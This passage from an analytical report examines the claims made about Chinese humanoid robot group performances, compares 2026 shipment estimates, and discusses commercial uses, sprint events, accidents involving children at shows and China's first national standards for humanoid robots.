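They also differ on what happens when a robot drops out. 闪电新闻 reports that one robot going offline does not disturb the formation, which would be true if the others kept dancing and left a gap. Antipov goes further and says the software can move the remaining robots to preserve the formation. The performance did not test this feature, because all 110 robots reportedly finished without an error. AgiBot could have demonstrated it by switching off a robot mid-dance.

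Xinhua reports that there was "no real-time human control". *百台机器人齐舞，挑战吉尼斯！* (徐 and 张, 2026, 紫牛新闻) reports that one person with one computer could direct all the robots. Both reports can be true if that person started the programme and supervised it without steering any robot.

It isn't clear whether the robots danced indoors. Le Fil Robotique calls the setting controlled and says the UWB equipment was presumably installed in the hall beforehand. 浦东观察 writes that the robots had left the simple indoor environment for a sunlit open area, where other robots and passers-by blocked the positioning signals. Sunlight doesn't disturb UWB radio, so it would matter only if the robots also used cameras or laser scanners, which it can disturb.

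Besides the count of 110, which the adjudicator confirmed according to IT之家, people on site could check some of the statements, but not the ones about the technology:

| Statement about Jinan | Where it comes from | Could someone on site check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 110 robots danced at the same time | the adjudicator | yes, by counting |
| The dance lasted 5 minutes 43 seconds | several news reports | yes, with a stopwatch |
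| The robots made no errors | IT之家, Antipov | falls and collisions, but not small errors |
| Nobody steered the robots | Xinhua | only partly, since an operator had a computer |
| The robots were ordinary production models | AgiBot | no, this would take an inspection |
| They were in step to the millisecond | AgiBot | no, this would take a high-speed camera |
| UWB was accurate to within 10 centimetres | AgiBot | only with separate measuring equipment |
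| LinkBots can compensate for a lost robot | 闪电新闻, Antipov | only if a robot had dropped out |

The dance is indirect evidence that the positioning worked. Robots that drifted as fast as Shehata's G1, in different directions, would probably have bumped into each other within six minutes, especially when changing formation. AgiBot must have corrected their positions somehow, unless the robots walk much more accurately than the G1 or stood very far apart. Nobody has published how far apart the robots stood, how many rehearsals they had or how many times they fell in rehearsal.

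### Running at the Spring Festival Gala

Unitree used a different method to keep its robots in position at the Spring Festival Gala on 16 February 2026, where they performed martial arts with swords and nunchucks alongside people from a kung-fu school. Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) reports that the stunts relied on AI algorithms and 3D lidar. It also reports Unitree's claim that groups of robots changed places at up to 4 metres per second.

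A robot with lidar can find its position without radio anchors by comparing the distances it measures with a map of the stage. But other performers block the laser beams, so a robot in the middle of a dense group may detect little except its neighbours. The Xinhua article doesn't explain how Unitree dealt with this.

At such speeds, timing errors cause larger position errors. A robot that is 7 milliseconds late is less than 4 millimetres out of place at 0.5 metres per second, but almost 3 centimetres at 4 metres per second. At the higher speed, a delay of 0.1 seconds puts it 40 centimetres out of place, which could be enough to hit someone. The gala was therefore in one way a harder test than a slow dance with many more robots.

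Xinhua doesn't say how many robots Unitree had at the gala, but it reports that six robots from another company, MagicLab, danced in time with pop singers. The gala is therefore weaker evidence about large groups than Jinan. But it was broadcast live, so a collision would have been hard to hide.

### EngineAI's claim of more than a hundred

EngineAI's developers claim they can synchronise movements to the millisecond and coordinate more than a hundred machines. The T800's first public show under group control, in Longgang, used 20 robots, at most a fifth of that number.

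The claim is plausible for timing, since synchronizing 100 clocks is hardly more difficult than synchronizing 20. But collisions become a bigger problem as the group grows, because 20 robots form 190 pairs that could collide and 100 robots form 4,950. Only near neighbours risk colliding while the robots stay in place, but many more pairs come close to each other when the formation changes.

Antipov doesn't mention the T800s changing formation. If they stayed roughly in place for a few minutes, with enough space between them, they may not have needed any position correction. AgiBot used more than five times as many robots in Jinan, and they did considerably more.

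According to Antipov, EngineAI has not described in detail the design of the system, the communication protocol, how the robots avoid collisions, or what they do when they lose the connection.

The design would show whether each T800 stores its routine and whether it can track its position on the street. No report mentions ultra-wideband (UWB) radio for these robots, and if they were the cheapest edition, they had no lidar.

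The protocol matters because hundreds of phones in a crowd compete for the same radio channels. It also matters for security, because anyone who could imitate the start signal could set 1.5 tonnes of robots in motion.

Avoiding collisions could mean anything from chalk marks on the ground to robots that detect a neighbour's arm and stop. Wide spacing is cheap and works well for a show, but would be useless in a crowded warehouse.

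A lost connection is the most awkward case. A robot on wheels can stop where it is, but a T800 that freezes in the middle of a kick will fall, perhaps onto the robot next to it. It would be safer for the T800 to finish the stored routine without corrections, or to move into a stable stance and wait. At a drift of 15 centimetres a minute, it would have some time to do either.

### One system or several?

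Akten's article contradicts itself on whether the different makes of robot shared a system. It also doesn't specify whether the coordination was central or distributed, so Akten probably didn't know how the robots were connected.

Each make of robot probably ran under its own system, since groups that took turns didn't need to be connected. Connecting them would also have taken a lot of work, judging by the G1's awkward handover between programs. AgiBot's X2s could have used LinkBots, though no report mentions it.

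Organisers can easily make several systems look like one by giving every operator the same music and the same start time. The groups will then dance together, even though their software never exchanges a message. Film of a mixed performance would therefore not prove that the robots shared a system.

*2026世界机器人大会* (陈, 2026) covers a discussion among more than 60 researchers and entrepreneurs at the World Robot Conference in August. Their open questions still included whether robots of different brands could communicate with each other and which robot would take over when another went offline. If someone had connected three competing brands by November, their makers would have had good reason to advertise it.

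### Planning together

In a centrally timed show, people choose the steps, the slots and the start time beforehand, and the robots follow them. Robots that plan together have to divide a task among themselves and change the division when something unexpected happens.

Yu Huan, co-founder of a Hangzhou robotics company, gave an example at the August discussion. Several drones search different parts of a building, and when one finds a closed door, it calls a mobile robot arm to open it. This step could not have been scheduled in advance because nobody knew about the door.

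Yu also explained that a central computer becomes a weakness because it has to handle more messages as it directs more machines, and the whole group may stop if it fails. Starlings avoid this by watching only the birds near them.

Robots can keep a formation in a similar way. Each one compares the distances to its neighbours with the distances it should have, and moves to reduce the errors. For robots in a row, the rule could be

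speed = *k* · (sum of the errors),

where *k* sets how strongly the robot reacts. Suppose a robot should be 1 metre from each neighbour but stands 1.2 metres from the one on its left and 0.8 metres from the one on its right. Both errors tell it to move 0.2 metres left. With *k* = 0.5 per second, it starts moving left at 0.2 metres per second and slows down as the gaps become equal. It needs no central computer and no knowledge of the rest of the row. But this is still not planning, since someone has to choose the formation first.

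Local rules can also go wrong. Lü Feng, who runs a company that makes logistics robots, described two robots that meet in a narrow passage. If each backs up to let the other through and then both move forward, neither gets past. A simple priority rule would solve this for two robots, but a hundred robots would have many more such conflicts. Lü warned that a hundred robots may not work together smoothly even if ten do.

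Companies use words such as "swarm" for all of these things. In Newsgd's *UBTECH's humanoid robots power swarm intelligence at ZEEKR*, UBTECH announces the first joint training of humanoids in a car factory and calls it a step from single robots to swarm intelligence. A caption in *机器人走个方阵，有什么难的？* (2026), from the broadcaster CCTV's website (央视网), says 80 robots made by Booster lined up and changed formation by themselves. If the robots worked out their places among themselves, that would go further than a fixed timetable, but the caption doesn't explain how they did it.

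In a study from autumn 2026, Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence connected almost as many robots as danced in Jinan, but did so to let them learn from one another's experience. When one robot kept failing at part of a task, the software searched for a successful attempt by another and used it for training. 新华网's *百台机器人如何“向同伴学习”？* (2026) reports that the success rate in packing phones rose from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with nearly 100, for the same training time. 钛媒体's *智元发布CEL群体经验学习* (2026) gives the exact number of robots as 96 and reports an overall success rate of 97.5% in five tasks, including folding clothes and arranging flowers.

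This is good evidence that a large group of robots can learn faster than a small one. But a robot that has learned from 95 others can still pack its phone without coordinating with them.

The study also gives a rare figure for reliability. The 96 robots lost 1.3% of their working time to faults, so on average slightly more than one was out of action. If 110 dancing robots had the same fault rate, independently of one another, all of them would be working only about 24% of the time. The dancers in Jinan had to last less than six minutes, and technicians could check them just before the start, so the chance that all of them would be working was much higher. In a group that works all day, robots would routinely drop out, and the others would need a way to take over their work.

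## What humanoid robots are bought and used for

Most humanoid robots sold in 2026 went to shows, schools, laboratories and centres that collect training data. Factories and warehouses took a smaller but growing share, and hardly anyone has published how fast or reliably the robots work there. A dance like the one in Longgang is therefore close to what many customers buy these robots for, but it is much weaker evidence of how well they would do the jobs that makers hope to sell them for next.

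The sales figures use "humanoid" in the manufacturers' loose sense, which includes robots on wheels.

### Shipments in the first half of 2026

Three market research firms counted the humanoid robots shipped worldwide from January to June 2026. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026).

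Two Chinese industry groups published much higher shipment figures. An alliance that promotes uses for humanoids claims that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). A committee of people from the industry claims more than 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

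| Who counted | Robots shipped | Covers | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | world | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | world | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | world | over 8,600 | — |
| Chinese alliance | over 30,000 | Chinese makers | — | — |
| Chinese committee | over 40,000 | China | — | — |

The committee may have confused production with shipments. According to *今年我国人形机器人整机产品产量预计将突破10万台* (李, 2026), China's industry ministry also gives a figure of more than 40,000 for the half-year, but for robots built. The ministry expects production to exceed 100,000 for the whole year.

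Even so, unsold stock probably can't explain the whole gap. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, cites company filings showing that Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. If every maker had shipped the same proportion, 40,000 robots built would mean about 38,600 shipped. A broader definition of "humanoid" is a likelier cause. Small, cheap humanoids for children and companionship have started to sell online in China, and a count that includes all of them would be much higher. 廖 notes that the committee did not disclose how it counted, and the research firms' public summaries don't explain their methods either.

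The market research firms can be wrong about individual makers too. IDC ranked AgiBot first for 2025 with about 5,200 robots and Unitree second, but CGTN (2026) reported that Unitree's own total was higher. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint's figure for Unitree is almost a fifth higher than Smart Analytics Global's.

The market estimates all show China dominating, though their percentages measure different things. Smart Analytics Global puts Chinese makers at over 97% of shipments and Chinese customers at over 85% of demand. IDC puts Chinese customers' share of demand at 77.9%. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) reports that the American makers Figure AI and Tesla each shipped at most a few hundred robots in 2025. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid models, which will make it harder for Chinese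 companies to sell there.

IDC puts the value of the half-year's shipments at over $740 million, or about $30,000 per robot. Shipments grew by 432% in a year and their value by 323%, so the average price fell by about a fifth.

### What the buyers do with them

Counterpoint Research estimates that entertainment, data production and research together accounted for over 60% of shipments. Service and guidance, such as greeting customers in shops, accounted for about 19%, manufacturing for 13% and warehousing for 5%. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 robots in six months.

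IDC's split is similar. Research and education, shows, and government data centres took 69% of shipments, down from 83.8% in 2025. These data centres produce training data for AI models by recording the movements of robots as people guide them through tasks such as folding or sorting.

Smart Analytics Global seems to contradict both firms. It classes more than 70% of shipments as "industrial and commercial", up from about 50% a year earlier, and TechRepublic concludes that humanoids are starting to "clock in for work". But Counterpoint's figures for services, factories and warehouses add up to only 37%. The firms probably categorize purchases differently. A robot that a hire company buys for paid performances, for example, fits under both commercial use and entertainment. Without a definition of "commercial", the 70% figure is poor evidence that robots have moved into factories.

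Still, humanoid robot use is shifting away from shows and research. IDC counted more than 18,000 robots for all of 2025, so about 2,900 went to uses outside its three big categories. In the first half of 2026 alone, about 7,700 did. Shipments to the three big categories also grew fast, from about 15,000 in all of 2025 to about 17,000 in the first half of 2026, but their share of the total fell.

### Shows as a business

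Lei Yonglin rents out robots in Changsha, in central China. He told China Daily that he had built up six humanoids and six robot dogs in about a year, and that they earned 3,000 to 5,000 yuan a show (430 to 720 dollars). If that is the fee for one robot, a T800 at the basic price of 180,000 yuan would pay for itself in 36 to 60 shows, not counting staff, transport and repairs. At one booking a week, that would take about a year, provided the robot lasted that long and audiences stayed interested.

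Software helps with the second problem. Lei said one of his robots could barely walk when he bought it, but could run six months later and now has more than a dozen routines. A new routine takes 30 minutes to install.

Counterpoint Research describes two lines of small robots, AgiBot's X series and Unitree's G1, as the workhorses of this trade. It reports that the X2 is widely used by Chinese companies that rent out robots for performances. The presence of G1s and X2s beside the T800s in Longgang is therefore less surprising.

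AgiBot's largest reported entertainment job is at a theme park in Hengqin, in southern China. 紫牛新闻's *中国人形机器人上半年出货量占全球比重约77.9%* (2026) reports that more than 300 of its robots have worked there eight hours a day since 24 September, guiding visitors, performing and playing table tennis with them. If the figures are right, this tests the robots' endurance far more than a record attempt does. Three hundred robots working eight hours a day total 2,400 robot-hours daily, compared with about 10 for the dance in Jinan and a minimum of about 2.5 for the title in Longgang. But the figures come from AgiBot, which hasn't published how many robots break down in a day or how often staff have to help them.

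AgiBot also has 100 robots greeting customers in shops for more than ten hours a day. The Chinese report identifies the shops as those of 爱仕达, a cookware maker. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) calls them "ASDA stores", which could be mistaken for the British supermarket chain.

AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 was nearly 2 billion yuan, almost twice its revenue for all of 2025, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Unitree, which also sells robot dogs, made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026.

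It is harder to tell how much of this demand would remain without state support and purchases. Chan cites an estimate by Morgan Stanley that Chinese orders for humanoids exceeded 2 billion yuan in 2025, and that many came from state-owned companies, for power plants, data centres or entertainment. IDC also attributes part of the Chinese market's growth to support and purchases by local governments, industrial parks and state companies, according to 第一财经's *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成* (2026). Lei's bookings are better evidence of ordinary demand than a festival that a district government reportedly helped to organise.

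### Factories and warehouses

Robotera, a Chinese robot maker, says it has more than 100 parcel-sorting robots in 15 warehouses, or about seven in each. Global Times repeats the figure from Reuters, along with a statement by another company, DexForce, that its robots pack mobile devices at a Lens Technology factory. Neither claim includes a sorting speed or an error rate.

AgiBot's G2 robots test tablets at a factory in Nanchang, including their sound and radio emissions, and Gasgoo reports that they keep up with the production line. The G2 has wheels, as does the heavy-load model launched in January by Galbot, the third-largest maker in Counterpoint's count. Robots have little need for legs on a flat factory floor, so even if the G2 succeeds, that would not show that a dancing robot could do the same work.

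UBTECH's Walker S robots have carried, sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines. The company sold 1,079 full-size humanoids and related services in 2025 for about 820 million yuan, according to 廖. That is 760,000 yuan each, more than four times the price of the cheapest T800. UBTECH has raised its target for Walker S deliveries in 2026 to 5,000. By Counterpoint's count, it shipped about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half, so it would have to deliver most of the 5,000 in the second half to meet the target.

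None of these accounts compares a robot with a human worker. Such a comparison needs at least the robot's speed, its error rate and the time it can work without help. The error rate strongly affects how much labour a robot saves. If a robot sorts 600 parcels an hour and needs help with 2% of them, it stops 12 times an hour. If each stop takes a person one minute to fix, one person can look after five robots. If the robot needs help with 10% of the parcels, it stops 60 times an hour, so every robot needs a full-time attendant and the warehouse saves no labour.

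The phone-packing robots in the study by Tsinghua, AgiBot and Infinigence succeeded 98.3% of the time. At that rate, one person could supervise several robots if they work about as fast as people. But the success rate alone doesn't show whether the robots are cheaper than people, because that also depends on their speed.

Reflections and dust in real workplaces also interfere with robots' sensors, and continuous running strains their cooling and parts, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In June the industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies started a programme to get humanoids into regular use in selected jobs by the end of 2026. The ministry now lists more than 300 priority uses for testing and deployment, including logistics, restaurants and housework. Many of the tests are still at an early stage.

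Housework seems further off. A customer in Beijing told Chan about a cleaning service in which a robot with arms tidied shoes, folded clothes and changed rubbish bags. A human cleaner came with it. The customer was impressed but found the robot slow and too big for a small home.

### Sprint records and fire extinguishers

The World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026, are better evidence of athletic ability than any dance because the robots had to perform in public against the clock. *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans* (Ibrahim and Chan, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 humanoids took part in 51 events.

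On the first day a Tiangong Ultra, a robot made by the Beijing company X-Humanoid, ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that the same model ran 8.86 seconds on the fourth day and 8.64 on the fifth. Another X-Humanoid robot reached 2.88 metres in the standing high jump, three times the previous year's best result.

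Several runners in the final, including the winner, then crashed into a padded barrier beyond the finish line. Some gave off sparks, staff sprayed the robots on the ground with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers.

A sprinter that averages 11.6 metres per second has a lot of speed to lose. Even if it slows by 3 metres per second every second, it needs

11.6² / (2 × 3) ≈ 22 metres

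to stop. The race rewarded only the time to the line, so the teams had little reason to spend effort on what came after. Shehata's G1 had a gentler version of the same problem when it finished its dance and fell because the recording had no proper ending. In both cases the robot did the difficult part well and failed at something that any human performer does without thinking.

A running track is also predictable. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) reports that only 38% of the teams at the Beijing half marathon in April let their robots navigate fully autonomously on a course with slopes and sharp turns. The winning team was among that 38%, and the scoring favoured autonomy. The August games also included housework, hotel service and emergency response, but news coverage focused on the sprints.

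### The argument about mass dances

The best case for taking mass shows seriously comes from AgiBot. The company told Global Times that mass-producing a robot is an entirely different challenge from building a working prototype, because it requires supply chains, quality control and long-term maintenance. Keeping 110 robots working at once is harder than getting one through a laboratory video, so a successful dance in Jinan is evidence that AgiBot's robots are consistent as well as agile. The company had built 20,000 humanoids by September.

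Yao Qiyuan, a co-founder of EngineAI, compares dancing to a health check. He told China Daily that a person who can dance every day must be in good shape, and so must a robot. He is partly right, because a dance uses the motors, the battery, the balance control and most of the joints, and a fault in any of them may show. Audiences also pay for dancing, so makers don't need to justify it as a test for something else.

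Sceptics doubt that the skill carries over to other work. Jonathan Hurst, a professor of robotics at Oregon State University and a co-founder of the American robot maker Agility Robotics, told AP that true progress would mean humanoids working autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories and creating "real economic value". Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at the think tank New America, calls most humanoids "performative rather than functional". She told Chan that they are expensive, fragile and dependent on highly structured surroundings. Chibo Tang also considers their uses very limited, although his venture capital firm invests in robotics.

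A rehearsed dance leaves out most of what a warehouse robot has to do. The dancing robot doesn't have to recognise objects, decide what to do with them or pick them up. The floor is flat and the next step is always known. A robot running a policy like that of Xie and colleagues can dance without a camera, but no robot can sort mixed parcels without one. The Chinese trade site RFID世界网 wrote of Jinan in *智元110台机器人齐舞破纪录* (2026) that success in an ideal hall does not show that the robots could cope outdoors or on a production line. The site also expects the shows to make money more directly than other uses.

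Yao supports the sceptics on one point, having said that factory robots don't need to look human and that a single arm is sometimes enough. He thinks the human shape matters because it makes people willing to let robots into their personal spaces. That is a good reason to use humanoids as entertainers, receptionists and perhaps carers, but a poor reason to put a T800 in a warehouse.

The evidence supports AgiBot on production and the sceptics on work. Even on production, the Longgang record is weaker evidence than the Jinan record, because the organisers could have replaced a faulty robot between groups. State media have also become more careful. After the Jinan record, Global Times wrote that the next test was whether robots could do useful tasks reliably and at scale.

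In 2025 the Chinese government publicly warned of a bubble in the humanoid industry because sales and practical uses lagged behind, according to Chan. China then had more than 140 makers of humanoids. Smart Analytics Global counted about 4,800 robots shipped by all makers except AgiBot and Unitree in the first half of 2026. Divided among 140 companies, that is about 34 each, too few to pay for a production line.

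Rapid growth could still rescue some of them. IDC expects shipments of more than 750,000 in 2030, about 50% more than it predicted months earlier, while Smart Analytics Global expects 500,000. Forecasts that change this much are a weak basis for building factories. The government is also creating some of the demand through its June programme, which aims for the capacity to deploy tens of thousands of robots. Its warning about overinvestment has less force while it keeps helping companies find customers.

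### Accidents at shows

In spring 2026, a G1 was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-west China, when a kindergarten-age boy leaned in close and the robot's spinning kick hit him in the stomach. He was reportedly not seriously hurt. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), an article for The Asia Business Daily, also describes an accident in March, when a G1 dancing at a festival in Shanxi province injured a child with a swinging arm.

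Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot in Xinjiang had worked "as intended". This is believable but not reassuring, because a robot that follows a stored sequence without using a camera will complete its kick whether or not a child is in the way. The Russian state outlet RT en Español reports in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) that the boy's parents complained that staff had been operating the robot. The kick could still have been a stored sequence, since an operator may only press a button to start one.

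Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons, the weight of a 10-kilogram object. That is probably too low, because the force increases the faster the foot stops. If 2 kilograms of foot and shin move at 4 metres per second, they carry 16 joules. Stopping them within 4 centimetres takes an average force of 16 / 0.04 = 400 newtons.

A falling T800 is much more dangerous. If a 75-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, it releases

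75 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 590 joules,

as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from 12 metres. A robot that falls stiffly, like a pole, hits the ground with its head at about 7 metres per second, or 26 kilometres an hour. Only part of the energy would go into a person it landed on, but a blow from the head or shoulder could still badly injure a child.

Spectators should therefore stand further away than the robot is tall. A T800 that falls where it stands reaches 1.73 metres, or further with its arms stretched out. It may also stumble a step or two before it falls, so 3 metres is a more sensible minimum than 2. An emergency stop that cuts the power would make the robot fall. A barrier works even if the software fails, and it might have prevented both accidents with the G1s.

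### The first national standards

A month before the Longgang dance, China's market regulator announced the country's first six national standards for humanoid robots. Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) lists their subjects: general requirements, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, object handling, and platforms for testing robots in simulation. The standards take effect on 1 April 2027, so they did not apply to the dance.

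The standards are also voluntary. One is numbered GB/T 48317.2, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026), and the "T" marks a recommended standard. Robot companies helped to write the standards, which is normal for technical standards and brings in practical knowledge, but it gives the companies influence over the tests their own products will face.

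The main benefit of common tests may be that buyers can compare products. RFID世界网 reports in *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) that makers have until now measured performance in different ways, and it expects the tests to help with judging safety around people too. A standard test could replace some of the T800 maker's own figures with ones that can be compared directly with a G1's.

None of the six deals specifically with crowds. A rule for shows would have to cover how far the robot stays from spectators, who is allowed to stop it and how, and what it does when someone steps into its path. The ministry's draft plan for at least 100 standards by 2028 includes safety governance and a unique identifier for every humanoid, which would help investigators trace a machine after an accident. The ministry also wants more testing of product quality and a system to monitor the industry. If that system recorded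 accidents and breakdowns along with production, it would provide figures that makers have so far not published.
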